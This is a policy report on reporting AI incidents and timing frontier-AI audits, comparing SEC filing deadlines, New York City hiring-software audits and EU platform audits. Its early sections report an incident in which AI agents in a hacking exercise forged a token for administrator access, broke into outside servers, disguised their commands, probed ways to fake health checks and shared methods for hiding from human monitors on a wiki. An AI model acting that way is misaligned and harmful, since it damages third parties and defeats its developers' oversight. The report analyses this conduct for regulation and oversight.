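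OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had not disclosed everything as fast as it would have liked. It was dealing with the most severe incidents first, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. That is sensible for a review with limited staff, but it means the company alone decided what was severe. OpenAI said that notifying an organisation doesn't mean there was a security incident, and many of those affected asked it not to name them. By late September it had introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing unexpected behaviour by its models, according to The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI says models engaged with US govt sites in 'unexpected ways'*.

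### Whether the law would have required a report

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said after the attack that reporting such incidents is still voluntary. That is true under federal law. California's reporting duty had applied since January 2026, but its definition probably does not cover this case.

California and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same four ways. Three require actual harm: death or injury from a theft of model weights, death or injury from a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported any of these harms from the Hugging Face attack. The fourth definition covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic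 risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

A regulator could make a reasonable case under the fourth definition. In June an agent used a forged access token to gain administrator control of Artifactory, and in July other agents disguised their commands and looked for ways to fake OpenAI's automated health checks. ExploitGym was designed to test whether agents could hack assigned targets, so deceiving OpenAI was not part of the exercise. An AI system that carries out cyberattacks without supervision is also close to what the laws mean by a catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that finding a software flaw is not deception, that the disguised commands METR saw were small experiments, and that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer.

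The disguised commands are some of the best evidence of deception, and METR didn't learn of them until mid-August. If OpenAI also learned of them then, and the forged token alone was not enough to start the 72-hour period, that period might not have begun until four weeks after the company knew its agents had broken into Hugging Face. California keeps incident reports confidential, so the public can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

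The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have fitted the case better. It covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and critical failures of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law follows California's approach.

Under the EU Code, a serious cybersecurity breach must be reported even if nobody is hurt. GPT-5.6 Sol had been publicly released, and one of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident to the AI Office by 25 July. It is less clear whether the duty covers the unreleased model that did most of the damage.

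None of these definitions clearly covers the German wiki case. The site was open to anyone, so the agents didn't need to break in, but they used it to share ways of hiding from human monitors. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* asks whether such an event is a research result, a safety failure or an incident that the public should hear about. A definition broad enough to include it could also cover thousands of trivial cases. A law could require immediate reports of serious events and a periodic list of the rest, which an auditor could compare with the developer's incident log.

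### Calls for an investigator with legal powers

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI chose the investigators and what they saw, and will decide what to do about the findings. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, has also said the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to invite outsiders in. Transluce and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, have called for an investigative body with the power to demand records.

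OpenAI points out that it let the researchers into its offices, supported publication, and said it would use what it had learned to improve future investigations. METR confirms much of this cooperation. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand transcripts that the company said were unredacted, made nine researchers available for questions, and invited the team back twice when the data proved incomplete. A hostile company under a court order might have provided less and taken longer to do it.

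But METR says it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators again, and that this influenced some of its decisions while drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI had also restricted access to the main model, so METR couldn't run it to test why the agents had behaved as they did. An official body would not need to worry about being invited back. It could choose its own dates, and it could order a company to preserve such a model and allow supervised tests on it.

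Two US bodies show the difference legal powers make. The NTSB can compel companies to produce records, and its reports can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to stay silent. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which questioned Microsoft about its stolen key, had no power to compel anyone, so it depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. The government dismissed its members in January 2025.

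Developers can object that their logs contain trade secrets and material useful to attackers. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, replies that outsiders already inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets. Staffing may be a harder problem, because few people can interpret these logs and an agency would compete with the companies it investigates to hire them.

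METR has proposed investigating incidents in two stages. A narrow first inquiry would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions, according to The Decoder. A longer second inquiry would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's planned repairs address the cause. As of August, nobody had independently checked OpenAI's repairs, because METR's agreement with the company excluded them.

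A body with access to several companies' records might also work faster than any one company alone. By 20 July Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's server, and OpenAI had held evidence of the Artifactory break-in since 5 July. An investigator who could demand both sets of records when Hugging Face announced the attack might have connected them before OpenAI did.

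## Whether deadlines improved audits in finance, hiring software and online platforms

In the Hugging Face investigation, two more weeks of work changed METR's findings, but a single case can't show how deadlines usually affect audits. Researchers would need many audits from before and after a deadline changed, and preferably audits of similar companies whose deadline stayed the same. US financial regulation comes closest to providing this evidence. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began giving larger companies less time to file their audited annual reports. New York City's audits of hiring software and the European Union's audits of large online platforms lack such a comparison group. But their auditors, like those of frontier AI, examine software and have few settled standards to follow.

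### Fewer days to file an annual report

US public companies file an annual report, the 10-K, with their accounts and the auditor's opinion on them. They used to have 90 days after the end of their financial year to file it. The SEC's *Final Rule* recounts that this limit had stood for 32 years when the agency proposed in April 2002 to cut it to 60 days for many companies. The shorter deadline was meant to make the reports more useful to investors.

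Many companies objected. The American Society of Corporate Secretaries told the SEC that almost half of the companies answering its survey might have to close their accounting systems early and rely on estimates to meet the new dates, while about 14 per cent already did so. It asked for at least 70 days. The companies had an interest in keeping their extra time, but their prediction that timely reports would rely more on estimates was specific enough to test.

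The SEC shortened the deadline in steps. It first planned to set a 60-day deadline for financial years ending in December 2004, but a second *Final Rule* describes the SEC's proposal to postpone that step by a year. The SEC later postponed the step again and limited it to the largest companies, measured by the market value of the shares that outside investors hold.

| Financial years ending | Under $75 million in outside shares | $75 million to $700 million | $700 million or more |
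|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 December 2003 | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| From 15 December 2003 | 90 days | 75 days | 75 days |
| From 15 December 2006 | 90 days | 75 days | 60 days |

These staggered dates work somewhat like an experiment. At the first step, mid-sized and large companies lost 15 days and small ones lost none. At the second, only the large ones lost time. If the economy lowered the quality of accounts in 2004, small companies' accounts should have worsened too, so a researcher can subtract their change from the change in the other groups. The comparison is imperfect because large companies differ from small ones in more than their deadlines, and because from late 2004 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also required mid-sized and large companies to have their internal controls audited.

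Companies filed earlier under the new deadlines, but by less than the full 15 days. Many had already been filing before the old deadline. According to Compliance Week, companies filed an average of seven days faster in 2005 than in 2004. Those just above the $700 million threshold file about a week earlier than those just below it.

*The impact of accelerated filing requirements on meeting audit report deadlines* covers 7,129 annual audits from 2007 to 2013. In that study, auditors of the largest companies signed sooner after the end of the year than auditors of mid-sized ones, even though their audits were more complicated. They also signed closer to their deadline.

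### Which companies gained and which lost

*Decision Usefulness and Accelerated Filing Deadlines* (Doyle and Magilke, 2013) tested whether earlier reports were more useful by measuring how strongly the stock market reacted when a 10-K came out. For mid-sized companies, the reaction fell significantly when the deadline moved from 90 to 75 days. For large companies, it did not change significantly at that step but rose significantly when the deadline moved to 60 days. "Significantly" here means the change is unlikely to be due to chance, though it may still be small.

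The mid-sized companies' result fits the opponents' warning, and the large companies' result at 60 days fits the SEC's argument. Neither result directly measures whether the accounts were accurate, because investors may react strongly to a false figure or ignore a correct one that the company has already announced in a press release.

The studies of reliability mostly found that the first cut to the deadline did harm. *Audit time pressure and earnings quality* (Lambert, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that the quality of reported profits declined, but only at companies whose auditors had fewer days between the end of the year and the date they signed. The decline was worse at mid-sized companies than at large ones, and worse after the first cut than after the second. A cause that affected every company in the group, such as a change in the economy, should also have lowered quality at the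 companies whose auditors already finished early. *Regulating the timing of disclosure* (Bryant-Kutcher, Peng and Weber, 2013) also found harm to the quality of financial statements.

The harm may not have lasted. Boland, Bronson and Hogan (2015) counted new misstatements, meaning errors that first entered the accounts just after a rule changed. Mid-sized companies became more likely to have one after their deadline moved to 75 days, but the likelihood fell again once audits of internal controls began. Large companies showed no increase when their deadline moved to 75 days or when it moved to 60. The mid-sized companies may have needed a year to adapt, or the control audits may have caught problems that the shorter deadline had caused. If the control audits explain the fall, a short deadline is safer when somebody also tests how the company keeps its records.

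### Why these measures of quality are imperfect

None of these researchers could repeat the audits, so they looked for traces that a poor audit tends to leave. One common measure uses accruals, which are the differences between a company's profit and its cash flow. A company that delivers $4 million of goods in December and expects payment in February counts the sale in that year's profit, before any cash arrives. It must also estimate how many customers will never pay. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from figures such as its sales and equipment, and treat unusually large ones as a sign that managers stretched their estimates and the auditor let them. However, a fast-growing business can have unusual accruals even when its managers report honestly.

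Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are firmer evidence because the company admits an error, but someone has to find the error first. If 80 out of 1,000 companies published seriously wrong accounts every year, and regulators and later auditors discovered 40 of them one year and 60 the next, restatements would rise by half even though the audits were no worse. Boland and colleagues reduce a related problem by dating each error to the year it began instead of the year the company corrected it, but they still can't count errors that nobody found.

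A restatement also doesn't show why the accounts were wrong. *Accounting Restatements* distinguishes deliberate misreporting from "optimal incompetence", in which a company spends little on its accounting because better systems would cost more than they are worth to it. Its model predicts that smaller and financially weaker companies will spend less on accounting. Some of the harm at mid-sized companies may therefore have come from accounting systems that could not produce figures any faster, whatever the auditor did.

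Frontier AI audits will lack even these signs at first. No Illinois rule requires an auditor or developer to withdraw a published audit report that turns out to be wrong. The closest equivalent is the supplemental report proposed in the FRONTIER Act. If rushed AI audits miss problems, outsiders will probably find out through a later incident or a whistleblower. A year without either could mean that the audits were good or that nobody looked for the problems they missed.

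### Work that piles up before the date

Later research suggests that deadlines harm audits mostly in the final days. Hansen, Glover and Seidel compared companies whose auditors signed more than a week before the deadline with those whose auditors signed close to it, on the day, or slightly late. The second group had more restatements and received more letters from the SEC questioning their accounts or disclosures. The biggest audit firms could limit the effect when they signed near the deadline, but not on the day itself.

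Reverse causation may explain part of this, because chaotic books both delay the auditor's signature and lead to restatements. The SEC's rule changes are better evidence because they moved the deadline for reasons unrelated to any one company's books. Auditors' own accounts also suggest that time pressure lowers quality. The 32 retired audit partners surveyed by Lambert and colleagues said that it made it hard to obtain and evaluate complex valuations, such as pension valuations, and to settle disagreements over corrections. In *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction*, more than 700 auditors reported working an average of five hours a week beyond the point at which they thought quality began to suffer, and often 20 hours beyond it in the busiest season. They named deadlines and staff shortages as two of the main reasons.

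Auditors also find it harder to object once the client has committed itself in public. Most US public companies announce their annual profits before the auditor has finished testing. *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* reports an experiment in which audit partners and senior managers were less likely to recommend a correction if the company had already announced its figures. The effect disappeared when the company's board had an active audit committee. An AI developer that releases a model and describes its safeguards months before the audit ends would put its auditor in a similar position.

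Spreading audit work over the year helps. *Auditors' Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality*, by Heo, Kwon and Tan, examines 1,016 audits from fiscal 2014, using the fieldwork dates and hours that South Korean law requires audit firms to publish. It defines a firm's busy season as the days when more than a fifth of its clients had fieldwork under way. Busy-season audits had larger unexplained accruals and more misstatements, and audit firms gave these clients fewer hours from experienced staff below partner level. The decline was smaller when auditors had done more of the work earlier in the year, but firms did not generally do more early work to prepare for the busy season.

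A deadline for some companies can also delay audits for others. Small companies kept their 90-day deadline under the SEC's rules, but *Unexpected Consequences* (Dong, Tate and Xu, 2020) found that they waited longer for their audits if their auditor had many clients with the new deadlines. They were also more likely to change auditors, and those that moved to a less burdened auditor had shorter delays afterwards.

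In Illinois, every developer that already counts as large on 1 January 2028 comes under the audit duty that day, and very few organisations can do the work. But Illinois sets no delivery deadline, so an overstretched auditor can take longer instead of cutting tests. The pressure would then cause late reports, as it did for the small companies, more than missed errors. If Illinois later added a tight delivery deadline and kept the common starting date, it would recreate the busy season.

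Very short deadlines for reporting events raise a related problem. Since 2004, US public companies have normally had four business days to report important events, such as the loss of a major customer, on Form 8-K. Watkins's *Consequences of Prescribed Disclosure Timeliness* compared filings that the faster deadline had probably constrained with ones it had not. When a constrained filing came out, investors disagreed more about its meaning, and the gap between well-informed and poorly informed investors grew. No auditor signs these filings, so the result is more relevant to 72-hour incident reports than to annual audits.

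### Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the previous year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city planned to apply the law from January 2023 but postponed enforcement twice while it finished the detailed rules. It began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

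The main test is the impact ratio. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selected, then divides it by the highest share for any group. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men (30 per cent) and 200 of 800 women (25 per cent), the ratio for women is 0.83. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can keep using the tool, although it may be sued under other laws.

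Missing records can change which group a tool appears to favor. In the same example, suppose another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected 40 of them. The ratio for women falls to 0.64 if those 40 were all men and the 160 rejected were all women, but women did better than men if the reverse was true. The city requires the summary to state how many applicants fell into an unknown category, so readers can at least see how much data is missing. Illinois does not clearly require its auditors to do the same for missing logs.

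The rules specify which figures to publish and what data to use, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they also leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits carried out under the law and found problems with the reliability of the data and with which groups the tests covered. Their company, Eticas, audits algorithms and built software to help employers comply, so it would benefit from stricter rules, but it also has experience applying the existing ones.

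#### Few audits, and no way to interpret the silence

Employers published only 19 audits in the law's first six months, according to a count by Groves and colleagues cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and the required notices to applicants from 13. These results don't show whether the other 373 employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have decided in good faith that its tool isn't covered, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues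 use the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

That discretion may also make the published audits unrepresentative. Almost all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have left their audits unpublished because they stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't apply to them.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the audits and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system. Auditors had trouble getting data, partly because the employer that needs the audit often doesn't own the software, and the vendor that owns it has no duty to the auditor. People in the field also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

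In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints from the public and had received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, which they did not prove. The difference suggests that the low number of recorded violations was partly due to how the department looked for them.

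The one-year limit therefore did little by itself. It set how recent an audit had to be but did not come with a list of the employers that needed one, so applicants and officials could not tell when an audit was late.

### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) avoids that problem by publicly naming the companies it covers, so anyone can notice if one of them publishes no audit report. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large" and publishes the list. It designated the first 19 services, including Facebook, TikTok, Google Search and Wikipedia, in April 2023. Each must pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises.

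The DSA also sets a deadline for each stage. The first group of platforms came under its duties in late August 2023, and their first audit reports were due within a year. A platform that receives recommendations has one month to explain in writing how it will carry them out, or why it won't. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. The first reports came out in late November 2024, and the same cycle puts the next two rounds in autumn 2025 and autumn 2026. Under these deadlines, the public waits at most 15 months to read about something that happened on the first day of an audit year.

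#### What a negative opinion means

DSA auditors give a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each legal duty. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. This rule is stricter than financial auditing, which allows qualified opinions. It also makes the overall opinion uninformative, because a platform that fails one duty receives the same negative opinion as a platform that fails 40. Even a platform with an independent 98 per cent chance of meeting each of 60 duties has only about a 30 per cent chance of meeting them all.

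Counting negative opinions across the published rounds would therefore show little about whether platforms improved. The number of duties each platform failed is a better measure, but it gives a missing contact address the same weight as a careless assessment of risks to children. Judging improvement requires knowing which duties a platform failed and whether it failed them again a year later.

If the auditor can't examine something or form an opinion, the DSA requires the report to explain why. A platform's auditor can therefore issue the equivalent of a disclaimer on one duty and conclusions on the rest. Anyone counting results should keep these disclaimers separate from negative conclusions.

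#### Criteria that platforms help to write

Auditors had trouble with the criteria from the start. The DSA, for example, requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner but doesn't give a number of hours. Under the Commission's audit rules, each platform supplies the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. If a platform chooses 48 hours, the auditor can test 300 reports against that limit. An auditor that considers 48 hours too slow can still reach a positive conclusion and add a comment about the benchmark, so a platform can pass by meeting a standard that its auditor thinks is weak. An Illinois auditor will face the same difficulty with a developer's safety framework.

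When the Commission consulted on these rules in 2023, accounting firms objected that an auditor can't give a high level of assurance against undefined terms. They also had little time to prepare, because the final rules appeared in the EU's official journal in February 2024, more than five months into the first audit year. By then, platforms had been keeping records without knowing exactly what their auditors would need.

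The Commission's own investigations offer a partial check on these audits, because it can demand documents and isn't paid by the platform. It opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023. In July 2024, four months before the first audits came out, it published its preliminary view that X had misled users with its paid "verified" badges, kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to data. It fined X €120 million over those matters in December 2025. The public heard from the regulator first in this case, but investigating one platform takes a team of officials, and the audits covered all 19 services in the same year.

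Comparing the auditors' conclusions with the Commission's decisions on the same duties over the same months would test the audits' reliability better than counting opinions. If auditors had often given positive conclusions on duties that the Commission later found platforms had breached, that would suggest weak audits. But the Commission has finished few cases and chose platforms it already suspected, so this comparison would not give an error rate for the audits as a whole.

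### Comparing the results

| Rule | Did the date change when findings appeared? | Did it change how many appeared? | Did it change how reliable they were? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC filing deadlines | Yes, by about a week | No, because these companies already had yearly audits | Worse at mid-sized companies after the first cut, possibly for a short time; less sign of harm at large ones |
| Local Law 144 | Unclear, because few employers published | Yes, but only 19 in the first six months | Unknown, because employers decided whether they were covered |
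| Digital Services Act | Yes, the first reports came out together by the legal date | Yes, the designated services had to publish every year | Unknown; the Commission's cases cover only a few services |

The DSA is the best evidence that a deadline forces disclosure, since no platform had previously had to publish such an audit. Local Law 144 also had a time limit and achieved much less, so the limit can't be the only cause. It probably mattered more that the Commission had named the companies covered by the DSA and could fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. In Illinois, it is less clear which companies are covered than under the DSA, but clearer than under Local Law 144. A developer's revenue is often known, but outsiders can't easily confirm how much computing power it used in training. The few largest developers will clearly be covered. If a company close to the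 threshold publishes nothing, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law, as with employers in New York.

Only the SEC studies measure how a shorter deadline affects reliability, and several differences limit what they can predict about AI. They concern deadlines for delivering an audit, which existing AI laws do not set. The finding that auditors did worse with fewer days suggests that adding such a deadline could make AI audits less reliable, but it is not evidence about the rules lawmakers have already passed.

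Financial records also last longer than AI training records. A company keeps its invoices, and its bank and customers hold copies, so an auditor given another fortnight can check more of them. Extra time helps less when software is deleting the evidence. In an AI audit, hiring the auditor earlier could improve reliability while an earlier delivery date reduced it. Studies using SEC data can't separate these effects because the companies in them already had auditors. Deadlines also don't fix bad records, as the Defense Department's nine disclaimers of opinion show.

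It is also unclear which group of companies frontier developers resemble. Financially, they are like the large companies that coped with both deadline cuts, because a developer big enough to need an Illinois audit can pay for extra staff. But their record systems are new, which makes them more like the mid-sized companies that struggled. By 2003, large companies had been closing their books every year for decades, with purpose-built software and auditors who knew what to expect, whereas no frontier developer has ever prepared its training logs for a statutory audit. Developers should avoid most of the harm seen in finance if it came from lack of money, but if it came from record systems that could not keep up, the first few rounds of AI audits are likely to be the worst.

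Researchers may never be able to run the same test on AI. The SEC's rules affected thousands of companies, enough to detect a modest rise in errors. If ten AI developers were audited each year and a tight deadline doubled the share of seriously wrong reports from 5 to 10 per cent, the expected number of bad reports over five years would rise from two or three to five. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, even if every bad report were discovered.

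## Publication, penalties and other ways to set a deadline

Most people will see only the public version of an audit report. The developer prepares that version under both the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House, so a careful audit can lose much of its value after the auditor signs it.

### From the signed report to the public version

Under the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the developer has 30 days after receiving the report to write a summary, redact the report and publish both on its website. It must also send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and officials who later ask to see the report get the same version. Another clause exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through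 a lawsuit.

The developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The Act creates no process for reviewing redactions. The Attorney General could sue, arguing that a heavily redacted report isn't the "compliant document" the Act requires, but would probably have to file without seeing the redacted text.

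The auditor of the developer that lost three months of transcripts might write, "Except for the possible effects of the missing transcripts for July to September, the developer substantially complied." The developer might black out "the missing transcripts for July to September" on the grounds that attackers could learn from it when the company was least able to trace an intrusion. Readers would know that the auditor had made an exception, but not whether it concerned three days or three months.

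A reader can still check that the report names the people who carried out the audit, describes their methods and conflicts of interest, and carries the lead auditor's signature, as required. The reader can also compare the developer's summary with the auditor's wording, and the promises in the published framework with the ones the auditor tested. If the framework contains twenty promises and the report discusses twelve, the reader can ask about the other eight.

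The reader can't examine the evidence or tell whether a redaction is justified. It's also hard to confirm that the developer met the deadline. The 30 days run from the day the developer received the report, and the Act doesn't require the report to state that day, the day the auditor signed or the period the audit covered.

The FRONTIER Act's annual compliance audit would work much the same way, except that the government would also get an unredacted copy. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives adds protecting the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" as a reason for redaction. That phrase could cover most of what an auditor writes about safeguards.

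The bill is stricter about reports from IVOs, the licensed outside assessors. The government would receive each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer couldn't keep officials from reading the original. The public version could omit only what is "reasonably necessary" to protect the interests the bill lists. If the Under Secretary for AI Security, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. Journalists and researchers couldn't start a review, and the bill exempts the government's copies from freedom-of-information requests.

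If an IVO reported the missing transcripts on 1 October, for example, the developer could publish a version of the report that hid them on 31 October. A state attorney general who asked for a review on 7 November would have an answer by 7 December. The bill sets no deadline for publishing a corrected version after that, but breaking the publication rule could cost the developer up to $1 million a day, which would give it a reason to publish quickly.

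Lawmakers could prevent many of these disputes by listing facts that a developer may never redact, such as the auditor's opinion, the period covered, the kinds of records missing and the number of entries tested. The auditor could also print a hash of the complete report in the public version. If the unredacted copy came out in a lawsuit years later, anyone could confirm that it was the one the auditor signed.

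### The cost of being late and the cost of being wrong

A developer whose audit is running late can miss the deadline or publish findings that nobody has fully tested. Let *p*₁ be the chance of a fine for delay and *F*₁ the size of that fine. Let *p*₂ and *F*₂ be the chance and size of a fine for a serious error. As far as fines are concerned, the developer gains by publishing weak findings on time when:

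*p*₁ × *F*₁ > *p*₂ × *F*₂

The chance of a fine for delay is usually high, because a missed date is easy to prove. A fine for error is much less likely, because the findings have to be wrong, somebody has to prove it, and the developer must have no valid defence.

The Illinois Act sets the same maximum fine for both, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue. The fine doesn't increase with each day of delay. The Act's only daily fine, of $1,000, applies to the separate statement that large developers must file with the state. The Act excuses false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, a defence that will often cover a developer that repeats its auditor's mistaken conclusion.

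Suppose, for illustration, that a developer faces a 90 per cent chance of a fine if it misses a deadline. Also suppose that weak findings have a 30 per cent chance of containing a serious error, that somebody proves such an error one time in ten, and that the good-faith defence fails one time in five. The chance of a fine for error is then 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.6 per cent. If each fine were the maximum $1 million, the expected fine would be $900,000 for missing the deadline and $6,000 for submitting weak findings.

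For now, Illinois developers rarely face this choice, because the Act sets no date for the auditor's report. If lawmakers added a delivery deadline without changing the fines, the cheapest response would be to cut a difficult audit short.

Under the FRONTIER Act, fines for developers could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a ten-day delay could cost $10 million. The cost of an error would depend on which document contained it and on whether a court treated a false statement as one violation or as a new one every day until the developer corrected it. The table uses the same invented probabilities and assumes a ten-day delay and an error left uncorrected for 300 days.

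| Document | Expected fine for delay | Expected fine for error, counted once | Expected fine for error, counted daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit report, if the state added a delivery deadline | $900,000 | $6,000 | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act transparency report | $9 million | $6,000 | $1.8 million |
| FRONTIER Act post-assessment report | $9 million | $30,000 | $9 million |

The transparency report is the developer's own description of a model at release. The bill would penalize an inaccurate statement in that report only if the developer made it "knowingly", and the bill too has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Neither protection applies to the post-assessment report, in which a very large developer tells the government how its IVO judged the company's safeguards and planned repairs. If a court counted an error in the post-assessment report daily,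 the developer would lose nothing on average by taking ten more days to check the report. If the court counted the error only once, delay would cost 300 times as much as error.

The bill's rule against false statements doesn't cover the developer's summary of its annual compliance audit. A developer that described a qualified opinion as a clean one might therefore escape a fine under that rule. Illinois, by contrast, bans misleading statements about compliance wherever the developer makes them. The Federal Trade Commission might still treat the summary as a deceptive business practice. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the commission could punish companies that break the White House accord in the same way. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties of its own and no technical standards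 for the audit.

Every company that must have an Illinois audit earns over $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. Bad publicity may matter more to developers, and a missed deadline is easier to report than a poorly designed test. A thorough audit can also expose a breach of the developer's own framework, which is a separate violation. If a thorough audit had a 30 per cent chance of finding a breach that a less thorough one would miss, and half of those findings led to a $1 million fine, thoroughness would cost the developer another $150,000 on average.

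Lawsuits can have the opposite effect, because a developer that expects to defend its audit in court has a reason to want a sound one. The Cato Institute argues that an outside audit would help courts distinguish recklessness from a true accident, and Mondaq reports that an audit can help reduce a company's liability for AI harms under one of California's new laws.

To make the two costs equal in the Illinois example, lawmakers would have to set the fine for error at 150 times the fine for delay. They could achieve more by making errors easier to discover. If auditors' evidence survived and second auditors rechecked enough reports to raise the chance of proving an error from one in ten to one in two, the ratio would fall to 30.

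### When the auditor is at fault

The Illinois Act does not fine auditors for bad work or protect them from lawsuits. An investor who lost money by relying on a careless report would have to sue under ordinary law.

The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from lawsuits, though not the auditors who carry out compliance audits. People could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they proved by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused it. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and drugs in public health emergencies. Roughly, the IVO must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knowing that it had no justification and disregarding an obvious and very serious risk. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack by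 an AI model couldn't sue the IVO that had assessed the model, even if the IVO had deliberately hidden the danger.

The argument for immunity is that few organisations would do the work without it. A team of fifteen people could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar loss. But immunity also removes one of the main reasons for an assessor to be careful, and complete immunity from property claims goes further than this argument requires. Germany, for example, caps company auditors' liability for ordinary negligence but not for deliberate wrongdoing.

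The bill relies instead on the threat of revoking an IVO's licence. It bans IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its list of fines doesn't cover that offence. The licensing rules would have to provide for revoking the licence of an IVO that fails to meet its obligations, which include reporting every six months. An IVO could lose its licence for a late report as well as a false one, and lateness is much easier to prove. An IVO with unfinished work has the same reason as a developer to submit something by the deadline, but it can do so honestly because the bill requires it to describe the limits on its assessment.

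### Other timetables, applied to the missing transcripts

Changing the fines can reduce the pressure for weak reports, and so can changing what the deadline applies to. To compare the options, suppose the developer used a new storage system for its reinforcement learning transcripts from July to September 2028. The system deleted each transcript after 90 days, so the first disappeared on 29 September and the last on 29 December. The developer hired its auditor on 31 December, received the report on 30 June 2029 and published it on 30 July. If the developer doesn't redact the gap, the public learns that day that the auditor couldn't check the transcripts from a quarter of the year.

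A delivery deadline is the simplest change. If the auditor had 90 days, it would report by 31 March 2029, and the public would hear about the gap by 30 April. The transcripts would still be gone, and the auditor would have less time to look for copies. If a contractor found a reliable set in May, an auditor reporting in June might give a clean opinion, while one reporting in March would already have issued a qualified one. Studies of the SEC's shorter filing deadlines also found some loss of reliability, at least at first.

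If the auditor published two reports, the public could learn about the gap in the records before the auditor reached a conclusion. Thirty days after being hired, the auditor would publish a list of the records it expected, the records it received and the developer's explanation for any difference. In the example, this preliminary report would appear on 30 January 2029, and the final report would still appear on 30 July. Air accident investigators already publish early facts separately from their conclusions.

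A preliminary report would also help with what Ziosi and colleagues, in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, call an evidence dilemma. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Officials could respond to a list of missing records without waiting for the auditor's opinion, for instance by ordering the developer to keep the rest. The main danger is that readers will treat the list as a verdict.

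A training run could instead trigger the deadlines. If an auditor had to be at work within 30 days of the start of a run that began on 1 July 2028, it would arrive by 31 July. It could then notice the 90-day deletion setting two months before the first deletion and ask the developer to change it. If the run ended on 30 September and the report were due six months later, the public would read a conclusion based on all the transcripts by 29 April 2029. However, lawmakers would have to define a run. Developers may continue reinforcement learning long after a model's release, and they could describe one long run as several short ones. A trigger based on computing power would be harder to avoid, provided somebody checked the developer's figures.

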